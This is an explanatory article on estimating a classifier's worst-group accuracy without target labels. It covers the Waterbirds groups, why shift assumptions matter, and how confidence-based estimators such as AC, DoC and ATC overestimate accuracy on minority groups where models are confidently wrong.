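# Estimating worst-group accuracy without labels from model agreement and confidence

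## What is worst-group accuracy, and what does estimating it without labels mean?

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, and its accuracy is the share of inputs that it sorts correctly. Researchers usually report average accuracy over a test set, which can be high even when the classifier fails on a small, recognisable kind of input. A frequent cause is a spurious correlation, in which some property of the input goes with the right answer in the training data without determining it. For example, most photographs of seabirds contain water, so a classifier can score well by detecting water. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from comment moderation, where mentions of certain races or religions go with toxicity in the training data. Classifiers trained on such data do badly on harmless comments that mention those groups.

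Developers can measure a failure like this if they have labelled examples of the inputs on which it happens. Often they have none from the setting where the model will run, because labelling is slow and expensive. Some researchers therefore try to predict accuracy from the model's outputs on unlabelled data.

### The four groups of Waterbirds

Much of the work on spurious correlations uses a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The label is either waterbird (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) or landbird (every other species). The background, either water or land, is the spurious attribute. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, and the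 remaining 5% of each have the opposite background.

Label and background together make four groups. Sagawa and colleagues report 4,795 training images, with 56 in the smallest group. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, lists all four group sizes. The percentages below are based on these sizes.

| Group | Training images | Share | Does the correlation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | yes (majority group) |
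| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | yes (majority group) |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | no (minority group) |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | no (minority group) |

In general, a group $g = (y, a)$ is the set of examples that share a label $y$ and a value $a$ of the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model $f$ handles worst:

$$\min_{g}\; P\big(f(x) = y \mid g\big)$$

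Papers often state the same quantity as worst-group error, the highest error rate across the groups.

A classifier that uses only the background would get both majority groups entirely right and both minority groups entirely wrong. On images with the same group proportions as the training set, its average accuracy would be (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795, or 95.0%, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

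Real networks are less extreme. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, in the usual way and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group. Their average weights each group by its share of the training set, so waterbirds on land count for 1.2% of it. If those birds are the worst group, misclassifying all of them would lower the average only to 96.6%. They also trained two models with a strong penalty on large weights, one to minimise the average training loss and the other to minimise the loss on the worst training group. The models' average accuracies were 95.7% and 96.6%, but their worst-group accuracies were 21.3% and 84.6%.

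Accuracy on the training images doesn't reveal the failure either. The ResNet50 with 60.0% accuracy on its worst test group had fitted every training image, including those from minority groups. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in models large enough to memorise their training data, where the smallest groups had zero training error and the highest test error. Only held-out examples reveal the failure, and a rare group has few of them. For this reason, the Waterbirds test set has equal numbers of each type of bird on land and on water. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy, counts 642 test images of waterbirds on land. With that many images, the 2019 paper gives a standard deviation of 1.9 points for a worst-group accuracy of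 63.7%. If only one waterbird in twenty were on land, as in training, there would be about 64 such images, and the same formula would give about 6 points. Worst-group accuracy is therefore fairly imprecise even when labels are available.

### What an estimator has to work with

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes the setup that most methods share. A label-free estimator takes a trained model, held-out labelled validation data from the source (the distribution that supplied the training data) and unlabelled data from the target (the new distribution where the model is meant to be used). It predicts the model's accuracy on the target without retraining or adapting the model. "Label-free" refers only to the target, since the methods use source labels to relate the model's outputs to its actual accuracy. Garg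 and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of difference between source and target, so each method relies on some assumption about how the two differ.

In Waterbirds, the source data are skewed only in the training set. The validation set has balanced backgrounds, although the dataset's creators warn that a typical application would have a validation set drawn at random from the skewed data. Half of the waterbirds in the balanced set are on land, compared with one in twenty in a random held-out sample, so tuning an estimator on it uses many more labelled examples of this group. Yu and colleagues list 1,199 validation images, the size of the balanced set, so their estimators presumably had this advantage.

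Label-free estimators mostly use two signals. One is confidence, the largest probability that the classifier assigns to any class for a given input. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example that 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. They found that modern networks tend to be poorly calibrated. On a dataset with 100 image classes, a 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while an older 5-layer network was less accurate but nearly calibrated.

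The usual fix is temperature scaling, which multiplies all the raw class scores by one positive number before converting them to probabilities (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). The method chooses the number that best fits a set of labelled examples. For example, a two-class model with scores of 2 and 0 has a confidence of 0.88. Halving the scores lowers the confidence to 0.73, but the first class still has the higher score. Temperature scaling therefore changes the confidence without changing the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

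A model is calibrated only with respect to a particular distribution. Garg and colleagues note that models calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on a new target, and Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels. A model calibrated on a mixture of groups can still be miscalibrated on individual groups. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.95 to every image in a dataset with the Waterbirds training proportions, and is right on 60% of waterbirds on land and 95.4% of everything else. Its overall accuracy is 95.0%, so it is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence on waterbirds on land, the smallest group, is 35 points too high.

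The other signal is agreement, the share of inputs on which two models predict the same class. Disagreement is the remaining share. Computing agreement requires a second model but no labels. Temperature scaling doesn't affect it because the predicted classes stay the same. Much of the interest in this signal comes from *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), which showed that, under a calibration condition, the average disagreement rate between separately trained copies of a network equals their average test error.

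### Two yardsticks

Researchers score estimators in two ways. Mean absolute error is the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and true accuracy. Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, asks only whether the estimator puts models in the right order. With $n$ models and $d_i$ the difference between model $i$'s predicted rank and its true rank,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

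which runs from 1 for a perfect order to −1 for a perfectly reversed one. An invented example with four models shows how far the two can part.

| | True accuracy | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 90 | 69 |
| Model 2 | 65 | 91 | 68 |
| Model 3 | 70 | 92 | 67 |
| Model 4 | 75 | 93 | 66 |
| Mean absolute error | | 24 | 6 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | −1 |

Estimator A would always pick the best model, but its estimates would badly mislead anyone deciding whether that model is good enough to use. Estimator B is never off by more than 9 points, but it would pick the worst model. Guessing 67.5 for all four models would give a mean absolute error of 5, lower than either estimator's, but would not rank the models.

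Yu and colleagues use rank correlation because only a few of the methods they test predict an accuracy. The others return a score that ought to rise and fall with accuracy, which is enough for choosing among models. They also considered R², a measure of linear fit, but rejected it partly because a few outliers can inflate it. In one of their cases, R² was 0.912 while the rank correlation was 0.475. The choice of metric tends to go with the design of the experiment. Garg and colleagues hold the model fixed and vary the target, so their errors show how well an estimator tracks one model's accuracy across targets. Yu and colleagues hold the target fixed and compare many models on it, including 30 on Waterbirds.

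For worst-group accuracy, the value usually matters more than how models rank. A hospital that wants to know whether a model is safe for some group of patients needs to know that its accuracy on that group is about 60%, and learning that it ranks second of thirty models does not help much. The direction of the error also matters, because only an overestimate encourages someone to deploy a failing model. Mean absolute error ignores direction, so an estimate 20 points too high counts the same as one 20 points too low.

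### Four situations

Papers on this subject differ in what they assume is available, and results from one situation often do not transfer to another.

The unlabelled data may be a sample of the minority group alone. Yu and colleagues test on Waterbirds this way, using only the 642 waterbirds on land as the target. For CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond hair is correlated with being female, the target is 180 images of blond men. Because no other groups are mixed in, an estimator that cannot detect the model's failure on that group here is unlikely to detect it anywhere.

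More often, the unlabelled data are whatever the model receives in use, with the minority group mixed in, and the estimator gives a single accuracy for the whole mixture. If waterbirds on land are as rare as in the training set, a drop in their accuracy from 60% to zero lowers the true average by 0.7 points. That change is too small to detect with an estimator whose typical error is one point.

Sometimes the validation data have class labels but no group labels. We can then count the model's mistakes, but we don't know which background each image has. This is common because annotating the spurious attribute takes extra work. Liu and colleagues explain that in the comment moderation task, an annotator would have to mark every demographic identity each comment mentions. Their training method doesn't need these annotations on the training set, but it still needs them on a small validation set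 for tuning.

Finally, there may be no data from the group at all. *AIM* (2025), a paper on interpretable image classifiers, describes a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. The validation and test sets still contain all four groups, so data from a group is missing only for someone who has to judge the model before seeing those sets. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sort evaluation methods by the test data they need. They put methods that use no test data in a separate class, which examines properties of the model or its training data, and they consider evaluation without test data generally harder.

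### Whoever knows the group knows the label

A minority group is partly defined by its label, so a sample known to come from one is already labelled. Anyone who collects images of "waterbirds on land", for example, has decided that each one shows a waterbird. The model's accuracy on the group is the share of those images it classifies as waterbirds, which can be counted directly, without estimation.

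The set-up is still legitimate as a controlled experiment, because the researchers withhold the label from the estimator. But a practitioner is unlikely to be in this position, and the set-up can distort the comparison. Some estimators give a higher score to a model whose predictions are spread over the classes, on the assumption that collapsed predictions are a bad sign. On a target made up only of waterbirds, a perfect model puts every image in one class, so these estimators can underrate it.

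What someone can collect without labels is a slice defined by the spurious attribute alone: birds on land, or chest X-rays of women. A simple background detector or a field in the patient record is enough to select it, and both labels occur in it. An estimate of the accuracy on such a slice is a realistic thing to ask for, but it falls short of worst-group accuracy. Write $A$ for the accuracy on birds on land, $\pi$ for the share of waterbirds among them, and $w$ and $l$ for the accuracies on the waterbirds and landbirds in the slice. Then

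$$A = \pi w + (1-\pi)\, l$$

Even an exact estimate of $A$ does not determine $w$. In the training proportions, waterbirds are 56 of the 3,554 birds on land, or 1.6%. A model that uses only the background scores 98.4% on this slice and zero on the waterbirds in it. Because $l$ cannot exceed 1, $w$ must be at least $1 - (1-A)/\pi$, which is zero in this example. If waterbirds made up a fifth of the slice, the same 98.4% would guarantee at least 92% accuracy on them. How much $A$ constrains $w$ therefore depends on $\pi$, which itself depends on the labels.

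## When can accuracy be worked out from unlabelled data at all?

Unlimited data would remove sampling noise but might still not determine a classifier's target accuracy. Suppose a developer knew the exact source distribution, labels included, and the exact distribution of target inputs. The only unknown would be $p_t(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label for a given target input. Garg and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that target accuracy is determined for every classifier if and only if the source distribution, the target input distribution and the developer's assumptions about the shift leave only one possible $p_t(y \mid x)$.

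The "if" half holds because anyone who knows the label probabilities can calculate the error. For the other half, suppose two candidate sets of label probabilities, $p$ and $p'$, fit everything the developer knows but differ on some target inputs. With two classes, 0 and 1, the developer could build a classifier that predicts 0 wherever $p$ gives class 1 a higher probability than $p'$ does, and 1 wherever $p$ gives it a lower one. On all those inputs the classifier is wrong more often under $p$ than under $p'$. Its error therefore has two possible values, and the developer cannot tell which is correct. For some other classifier the differences might cancel, but nobody could know that without knowing something about the labels.

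It follows (their Corollary 1) that no estimator is right for every kind of shift. Related problems have the same difficulty. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) calls estimating how common each class is in the target ill-posed, because different joint distributions of inputs and labels can have the same input distribution. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) has a similar impossibility result for methods that output a set of labels meant to contain the true one.

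### Covariate shift and label shift

Two standard assumptions do leave only one $p_t(y \mid x)$. Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while the label probabilities for any given input stay the same:

$$p_t(x) \neq p_s(x), \qquad p_t(y \mid x) = p_s(y \mid x)$$

Every target input must also be possible in the source, or there would be no label probabilities to carry over. Under label shift, the classes change in frequency while each class looks the same as before:

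$$p_t(y) \neq p_s(y), \qquad p_t(x \mid y) = p_s(x \mid y)$$

A flu epidemic causes label shift at a clinic if more of its patients have flu but the symptoms of flu are the same as before. The clinic has covariate shift if its patients are older than before but a patient of a given age with given symptoms is just as likely to have flu.

Either assumption allows importance weighting, in which each labelled source example counts in proportion to how much more common its kind is in the target. The target error of a classifier $f$ is

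$$\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\right] \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\right]$$

under covariate shift and label shift respectively. The class shares $p_t(y)$ in the second formula are unknown, but unlabelled data can supply them, since only one mixture of sufficiently distinct classes reproduces the target inputs.

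Garg and colleagues use a small example to show that the two formulas can give different answers on the same data. The input is a single number, which follows a bell curve centred on $\mu_1$ for class 0 and $\mu_2$ for class 1, both with standard deviation 1. Class 0 makes up a share $\alpha$ of the source, and the target inputs follow the same two curves mixed in shares $\beta$ and $1-\beta$. Let the centres be −1 and 1, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and let the classifier predict class 1 for any input above 1. Its source error is 26.1%.

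| | If label shift | If covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of class 1 in the target | 90% | 72% |
| Chance that an input at exactly 1 belongs to class 1 | 98.5% | 88.1% |
| Classifier's target error | 45.2% | 30.6% |

The classifier misses half of class 1, so its error rises sharply if 90% of the target belongs to that class. Under covariate shift, many of the additional target inputs near 1 belong to class 0, as inputs there did in the source, so the error rises less. Both explanations fit the source data and the target inputs exactly. Garg and colleagues also claim that the two errors differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong and comes from a sign error in the proof. With the cut-off at 0, both errors are 15.9%. Their conclusion needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

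Spurious correlations don't fit label shift, because when the backgrounds change, the target's waterbirds no longer look like the source's. Covariate shift is a better description as long as the bird alone determines the label. When the bird is blurred or half hidden, the background also helps predict the label, and the probability of each label given the image depends on the group sizes. Suppose a waterbird on land is ten times as likely as a landbird on land to appear as a particular blurred shape. With 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds on land, as in the Waterbirds training set, a bird with that shape has a 14% chance of being a waterbird. If the target has equal numbers of both on land, the chance is 91%.

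### Two labelling rules for the same pictures

The failure is clearest when shape and background always coincide in the source, so that every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. Suppose the target is a set of unlabelled pictures of waterbirds on land. A rule based on the bird's shape and a rule based on the background both fit the source labels perfectly, but they disagree on every target picture.

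A model that relies on the background predicts "landbird" for almost every target picture. Its accuracy is about 0% if the shape rule is the true one and about 100% if the background rule is. Collecting more unlabelled pictures doesn't help, because either rule could have produced the label of any picture. The model's outputs don't help either, because its confidence on waterbirds on land is distributed just as it is on the source's landbirds on land, where the model is nearly always right.

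Everybody knows that "waterbird" refers to the bird, but this is an assumption about $p_t(y \mid x)$ that comes from outside the data, so a formula that takes in confidences cannot use it. A person can sometimes apply it by hand. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) suggests inspecting maps of which part of an image each candidate rule depends on. In its running example, the source has cows on grass and camels on sand, and the label of a single picture of a cow in the desert would show which rule is correct.

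They also tested this on Waterbirds with both minority groups removed from the training data. Two ordinary networks combined reached 34.8% on the worst group. Their own method trains one network with two output layers. Both layers must fit the source labels while making predictions on unlabelled target images that are as independent of each other as possible. To choose between the outputs, the researchers labelled the 16 target images on which they differed most and kept the output that did better on them. Worst-group accuracy rose to 82.4%.

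Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out a candidate feature. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, illustrate this with points in a plane, where the candidate features are horizontal and vertical position. They assume that at least one feature both separates the classes in the source and places target points near source points with the same label. In one of their pictures, both features fit the source, but the target points fall far from all source points along the horizontal axis, which eliminates that feature. In another, target points fall close to source points along both axes, but the two features imply different labels, so only target labels can decide between them. Waterbirds on land are an example of the second case, because their shapes are familiar from the source's waterbirds and their backgrounds from its landbirds.

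### What a few minority examples change

The usual Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, 240 of them from the minority group. A rule that predicts the type of bird from the background gets all 240 wrong, so it doesn't fit the source data perfectly. Because the source contains images like those in the target, importance weighting can in principle recover accuracy on the minority group under covariate shift.

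Weighting labelled images to match the target can leave the accuracy estimate dependent on very few of them. If the target consists only of waterbirds on land, which make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, the correct weight is about 86 for each waterbird on land and zero for the other three groups. The weighted accuracy is then the share of labelled waterbirds on land that the model gets right. A held-out sample of 1,199 images in the training proportions would contain about 14 of them, so at a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error would be 13 percentage points.

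This calculation also takes the weights as known. Without group labels, someone has to estimate how much more common each picture is in the target than in the source. *Mandoline* (2021) notes that these ratios vary wildly when inputs have many dimensions, and that weighting works badly when source and target barely overlap. It instead computes the weights on slices, which are properties of the input that the user chooses, rather than on the raw input. The slices then have to capture the shift. A slice for "land background" would not be enough here, because it gives the 3,498 landbirds on land the same weight as the 56 waterbirds on land.

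Another remedy is to flatten the weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes doing this by raising each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the weights are unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ every source example counts equally, which gives the ordinary source accuracy. Flattening makes the estimate less variable, but when the model does poorly on a group that is rare in the source and common in the target, it tends to raise the estimate towards the source accuracy.

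### The assumption behind the practical estimators

Most practical estimators avoid weighting whole images. They reduce each input to a signal $s(x)$, often the model's confidence, and assume that the signal means the same thing in the source and in the target. In its general form, the estimate is

$$\hat{A} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[P_s(\text{correct} \mid s)\big]$$

Labelled source data show how often the model is right at each value of the signal, and unlabelled target data show how often each value occurs. The true accuracy is the same average with $P_t(\text{correct} \mid s)$ inside, so the bias is

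$$\hat{A} - A = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[P_s(\text{correct} \mid s) - P_t(\text{correct} \mid s)\big]$$

A positive value means that the estimate is too high. The bias is zero if, at each signal value, the model is right equally often in both distributions. We call this the stable-signal assumption. The bias can also be zero by chance, if overestimates at some signal values offset underestimates at others.

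Using confidence as the signal $s$ is a compromise between two extremes. If $s$ is the whole input, the assumption follows from covariate shift, but the estimate is importance weighting on images, which is noisy. If $s$ is a constant, the estimate is the source accuracy, which is easy to measure but ignores the shift.

Two estimators based on confidence fit the general form exactly. If the model is calibrated on the source, then $P_s(\text{correct} \mid s) = s$, and $\hat{A}$ is simply the average confidence on the target. The other is importance weighting by confidence, which gives each labelled source example the weight $p_t(s)/p_s(s)$:

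$$\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac{p_t(s)}{p_s(s)}\,\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\right] = \int p_t(s)\, P_s(\text{correct} \mid s)\, ds = \hat{A}$$

This version needs no calibration, because the source labels show how often the model is right at each confidence level. With finite data, it requires grouping confidence levels into bins, and Garg and colleagues found it highly sensitive to the choice of bins.

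ATC, which predicts the share of target examples above a confidence threshold $t$ tuned on the source, relies on a related condition. For any threshold,

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(s \ge t) - P(\text{wrong},\, s \ge t) + P(\text{correct},\, s < t)$$

so the share above the threshold equals the accuracy when confident mistakes are exactly as common as unconfident correct answers. Tuning the threshold makes the two equal on the source, and ATC assumes that they stay equal on the target. A stable signal doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a two-class model is calibrated everywhere, with source confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Its source accuracy is 75%, so the threshold is 0.625. If every target confidence were 0.7, ATC would predict 100%, although the true accuracy would be 70%.

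The same identity holds for agreement if we replace "confidence is above $t$" with "a second model agrees". The agreement rate equals the first model's accuracy when the two models give the same wrong answer as often as the first is right and the second disagrees.

### Why the signal changes its meaning for a minority group

Covariate shift alone does not guarantee a stable signal. The label probabilities for each input stay the same, but many inputs share one confidence value, and the mix of them can change. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that under covariate shift, label probabilities given the model's scores carry over if and only if inputs with the same scores have, on average, the same true label probabilities in source and target. This can hold even under a large shift. In their example, the inputs move from a bell curve centred on −0.5 to one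 centred on 0.5, and the calibration error stays the same because both the scores and the labels are symmetric around zero.

Spurious correlations have no such symmetry. Splitting the inputs by group $g$ gives

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s) = \sum_g P(g \mid s)\, P(\text{correct} \mid s, g)$$

Even if the model's behaviour within each group stays the same, moving from a source dominated by majority groups to a target made up of one minority group changes $P(g \mid s)$ completely. For example, the invented model from the previous section is equally confident on every image, and its accuracy estimate for waterbirds on land is 35 points too high.

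The size of the bias depends on how far the model's confidence drops on the minority group. In another invented example, the model's score for the true class is the sum of a contribution from the bird's shape and one from the background. The shape contribution varies from image to image with standard deviation 1, and the background adds 3 in majority groups and subtracts 3 in minority groups. The model is right when the score is positive, and its confidence depends on the size of the score. Majority groups make up 95% of the source, the target contains only minority groups, and $P_s(\text{correct} \mid s)$ is known exactly.

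| | Weak use of shape (average contribution 0.5) | Stronger use of shape (average contribution 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 95.0% | 95.8% |
| True accuracy on the target | 0.6% | 15.9% |
| Estimate $\hat{A}$ | 89% | 28% |

For the model that mostly follows the background, confidence is almost as high on the minority images it gets wrong as on the majority images it gets right, so the estimate is off by nearly 90 points. In the other model, shape and background favour different answers on minority images, so confidence on these images is typically low. The source labels show that this model is often wrong when its confidence is low, so the estimate is only 12 points too high. In both cases, the bird determines the label for every image.

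Trained networks show the same dependence on the group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied models that answer only when their confidence is above a cut-off. Across five image and text datasets, raising the cut-off improved average accuracy, as one would expect if confidence tracks correctness. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell as the cut-off rose, so higher confidence went with more errors in that group. On Waterbirds and two other datasets, it rose in some ranges and fell in others. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half of the examples, while accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. In models trained with group labels to do equally well on every group, a higher cut-off helped all the groups. Confidence may therefore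 be a more uniform signal in models whose accuracy gaps between groups have already been largely fixed.

Calibrating confidence without target labels is difficult. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) weights the source examples by $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ before calibrating, which again requires the unstable weights. Dong and colleagues avoid weights by training the model so that inputs with equal confidence have similar label probabilities in source and target. Their hardest digit-recognition test used a small network trained on two digit datasets and tested on a third, SVHN. Their method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 61.9 to 21.5 points, while calibration with target labels reduced it to 1.0. The method estimates the label probabilities with an extra output layer trained on source labels, so on a minority group these estimates could have the same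 reliance on the background that the method is meant to correct.

A model's internal representation may be a richer signal than its confidence. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that the genuine feature can be decoded from a network's internal representation even when the network scores 0% on the worst group. An estimator that used this representation could tell waterbirds on land from landbirds on land, but it would need labelled examples of both to learn how often the model is right on each.

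## How is confidence turned into an accuracy estimate, and what do confident mistakes do to it?

The standard formulas for turning confidence into an accuracy estimate are average confidence, DoC and ATC. They work well when a model's mistakes come with low confidence. They overestimate accuracy on a group where the model is confidently wrong.

### Average confidence and DoC

The average-confidence estimator (AC) assumes that the model is calibrated on the target, so that its accuracy there equals its average confidence. Writing $c(x)$ for the model's confidence on input $x$,

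$$\hat{A}_{AC} = \mathbb{E}_t[c(x)]$$

Modern networks are often overconfident, which makes this estimate too high. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the difference of confidences, DoC, as a correction. It measures how far average confidence falls between source and target, and subtracts the fall from the source accuracy $A_s$:

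$$\hat{A}_{DoC} = A_s - \big(\mathbb{E}_s[c(x)] - \mathbb{E}_t[c(x)]\big)$$

Suppose a model has 92% accuracy and average confidence 0.96 on the source, and average confidence 0.85 on the target. AC predicts 85% and DoC predicts 81%. (Readers who look the formulas up should know that Garg and colleagues print them as estimates of error, with signs that fit accuracy. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) has the accuracy versions.)

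The DoC estimate is the AC estimate minus the model's overconfidence on the source, meaning its average confidence there minus its accuracy. DoC is therefore exact if the model is equally overconfident on the target. Temperature scaling on source labels removes most of the source overconfidence, so AC and DoC usually give similar estimates afterward.

Guillory and colleagues tested DoC on 12 network architectures trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The targets were natural shifts, such as sketches, artistic renditions and video frames of the same kinds of object. Their main version uses a linear regression to convert DoC into a drop in accuracy. They fitted it on labelled images that they had altered artificially, for example by blurring. Assuming no drop gave a mean absolute error of 23 points, compared with 9.2 for AC, 7.2 for DoC without the regression and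 5.0 for DoC with it. Later papers, including Garg and colleagues', mostly compare against the version without regression.

Both estimators did far worse on ImageNet-A, whose creators used a classifier's predictions to pick unaltered photographs that would hurt performance. The 12 networks were on average 87 points less accurate there than on ordinary test images. AC was off by 47.6 points and DoC with regression by 38.9. Fitting the regression on natural shifts instead of artificial ones reduced that error to 29.3 points, which is still too large to be useful. Like ImageNet-A, minority groups consist of images on which the usual cues mislead the model.

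Let $o_g$ be the model's overconfidence on group $g$ and $o_s$ its overconfidence on the source. If the target consists only of group $g$, AC overestimates accuracy by $o_g$ and DoC by $o_g - o_s$. Correcting for the source therefore helps only to the extent that the model is as overconfident on the group as on the source, where the majority groups dominate.

### Average thresholded confidence

ATC, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not use the average at all. It works as follows.

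1. Give every labelled source example a score that is high when the model is confident.
2. Count the model's mistakes on those examples.
3. Choose the threshold $t$ that leaves exactly that many examples below it.
4. Score the unlabelled target examples. The share above $t$ is the predicted accuracy.

In symbols, with score $s$ and model $f$, the threshold satisfies

$$P_s\big(s(f(x)) < t\big) = P_s\big(f \text{ is wrong}\big), \qquad \hat{A}_{ATC} = P_t\big(s(f(x)) \ge t\big)$$

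Garg and colleagues tried two scores, the maximum confidence $c(x)$ from above and the negative entropy $\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability the model assigns to class $j$. Negative entropy is highest when one class has all the probability and lowest when all classes have equal probability.

Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that two scores give the same ATC estimate if they rank all predictions in the same order. With two classes, maximum confidence and negative entropy always give the same ranking, because both rise steadily as the larger probability goes from 0.5 to 1. With three classes, the rankings can differ. The probabilities (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) have a higher maximum than (0.50, 0.50, 0) but a lower negative entropy, because the first set is spread over all three classes.

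Temperature scaling also preserves the order of examples when there are two classes, so it cannot change ATC's estimate. Waterbirds and the usual CelebA task of predicting whether hair is blond both have two classes, so temperature scaling on the source cannot correct an ATC estimate that is wrong on one of their minority groups. With more classes, it can reorder examples and usually helps. It can make a large difference for AC and DoC, which use the confidence values themselves. On natural shifts of ImageNet, it reduced AC's mean absolute error from 18.1 to 6.0 points and DoC's from 8.1 to 5.8.

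The table gives mean absolute errors from Garg and colleagues' 2022 experiments, measured after temperature scaling. They used a 121-layer image network for photographs and satellite images, a small fully connected network for digits, and DistilBERT, a compact language model, for text.

| Source data | Targets | AC | DoC | ATC, maximum confidence | ATC, negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
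| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | a newly collected test set | 6.89 | 6.07 | 3.02 | 2.85 |
| ImageNet | new photographs and sketches | 6.02 | 5.76 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | artificially corrupted images | 8.51 | 7.90 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | other digit datasets | 14.81 | 14.56 | 2.40 | 3.50 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | later years and single regions | 12.84 | 4.45 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
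| Amazon (product reviews) | reviews by other people | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | comments sorted by the identities they mention | 11.03 | 10.99 | 7.14 | 7.14 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row. Garg and colleagues reported ATC errors of 0.4 to 5.8 points across CIFAR, ImageNet, MNIST and WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. But its error was 7.14 points on CivilComments, a WILDS dataset for detecting toxic comments. That row is the closest to the problem of minority groups, because its 18 targets depend on whether a comment mentions identities such as Muslim, Black or LGBTQ. ATC's errors reached about 20 points on subpopulations missing from the training data.

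Negative entropy did slightly better than maximum confidence in most of their experiments, but worse on corrupted ImageNet images. Maaz and colleagues compared several scores on text datasets with 6, 20 and 77 classes, found small differences and recommended maximum confidence.

### Two models with the same accuracy on every group

ATC can be exactly right on the source and badly wrong on a group. For example, a model might correctly classify 98% of the 900 majority images in a validation set and 40% of the 100 minority images. It makes 18 mistakes on the majority and 60 on the minority, 78 in all, so its overall accuracy is 92.2%. ATC sets its threshold so that the 78 least confident images fall below it.

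The procedure doesn't require those 78 images to be the 78 mistakes, or even to come from the same groups as the mistakes. Suppose models A and B are equally accurate on each group. For model A, 48 of the 78 images are minority images and 30 are majority images. For model B, 8 are minority images and 70 are majority images.

| Target | True accuracy | ATC for model A | ATC for model B |
|---|---|---|---|
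| Same mix as the source | 92.2% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Majority images only | 98.0% | 96.7% | 92.2% |
| Half majority, half minority | 69.0% | 74.3% | 92.1% |
| Minority images only | 40.0% | 52.0% | 92.0% |

Model B's estimated accuracy barely changes as its true accuracy drops by more than 50 points. At least 52 of its 60 mistakes on minority images are above the threshold, so the model is more confident in those mistakes than in 70 majority images, most of which it gets right. ATC would predict 100% accuracy for the minority group if none of the 78 images below the threshold were minority images, and 22% if all of them were. The validation accuracy is compatible with any estimate in between.

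AC and DoC have the same weakness. If model A's average confidence is 0.95 on majority images and 0.67 on minority images, its average over the whole validation set is 0.922, which equals its accuracy on that set. AC and DoC then both predict 67% for the minority group. If model B's average confidence is 0.922 on both groups, both predict 92.2% for the minority group.

For ATC, the error at any mix of the groups has a simple form. Let $m$ be the minority group's share of the source and $r$ its share of the target. Let $e$ be the model's error rate on the minority group, and $b$ the share of the group that falls below the threshold. Over the whole source, the images below the threshold and the mistakes are equally numerous, so any shortfall in the minority group must match an excess in the majority group. If each group looks the same in the target as in the source, ATC's estimate minus the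 true accuracy is

$$\hat{A}_{ATC} - A = \frac{r - m}{1 - m}\,(e - b)$$

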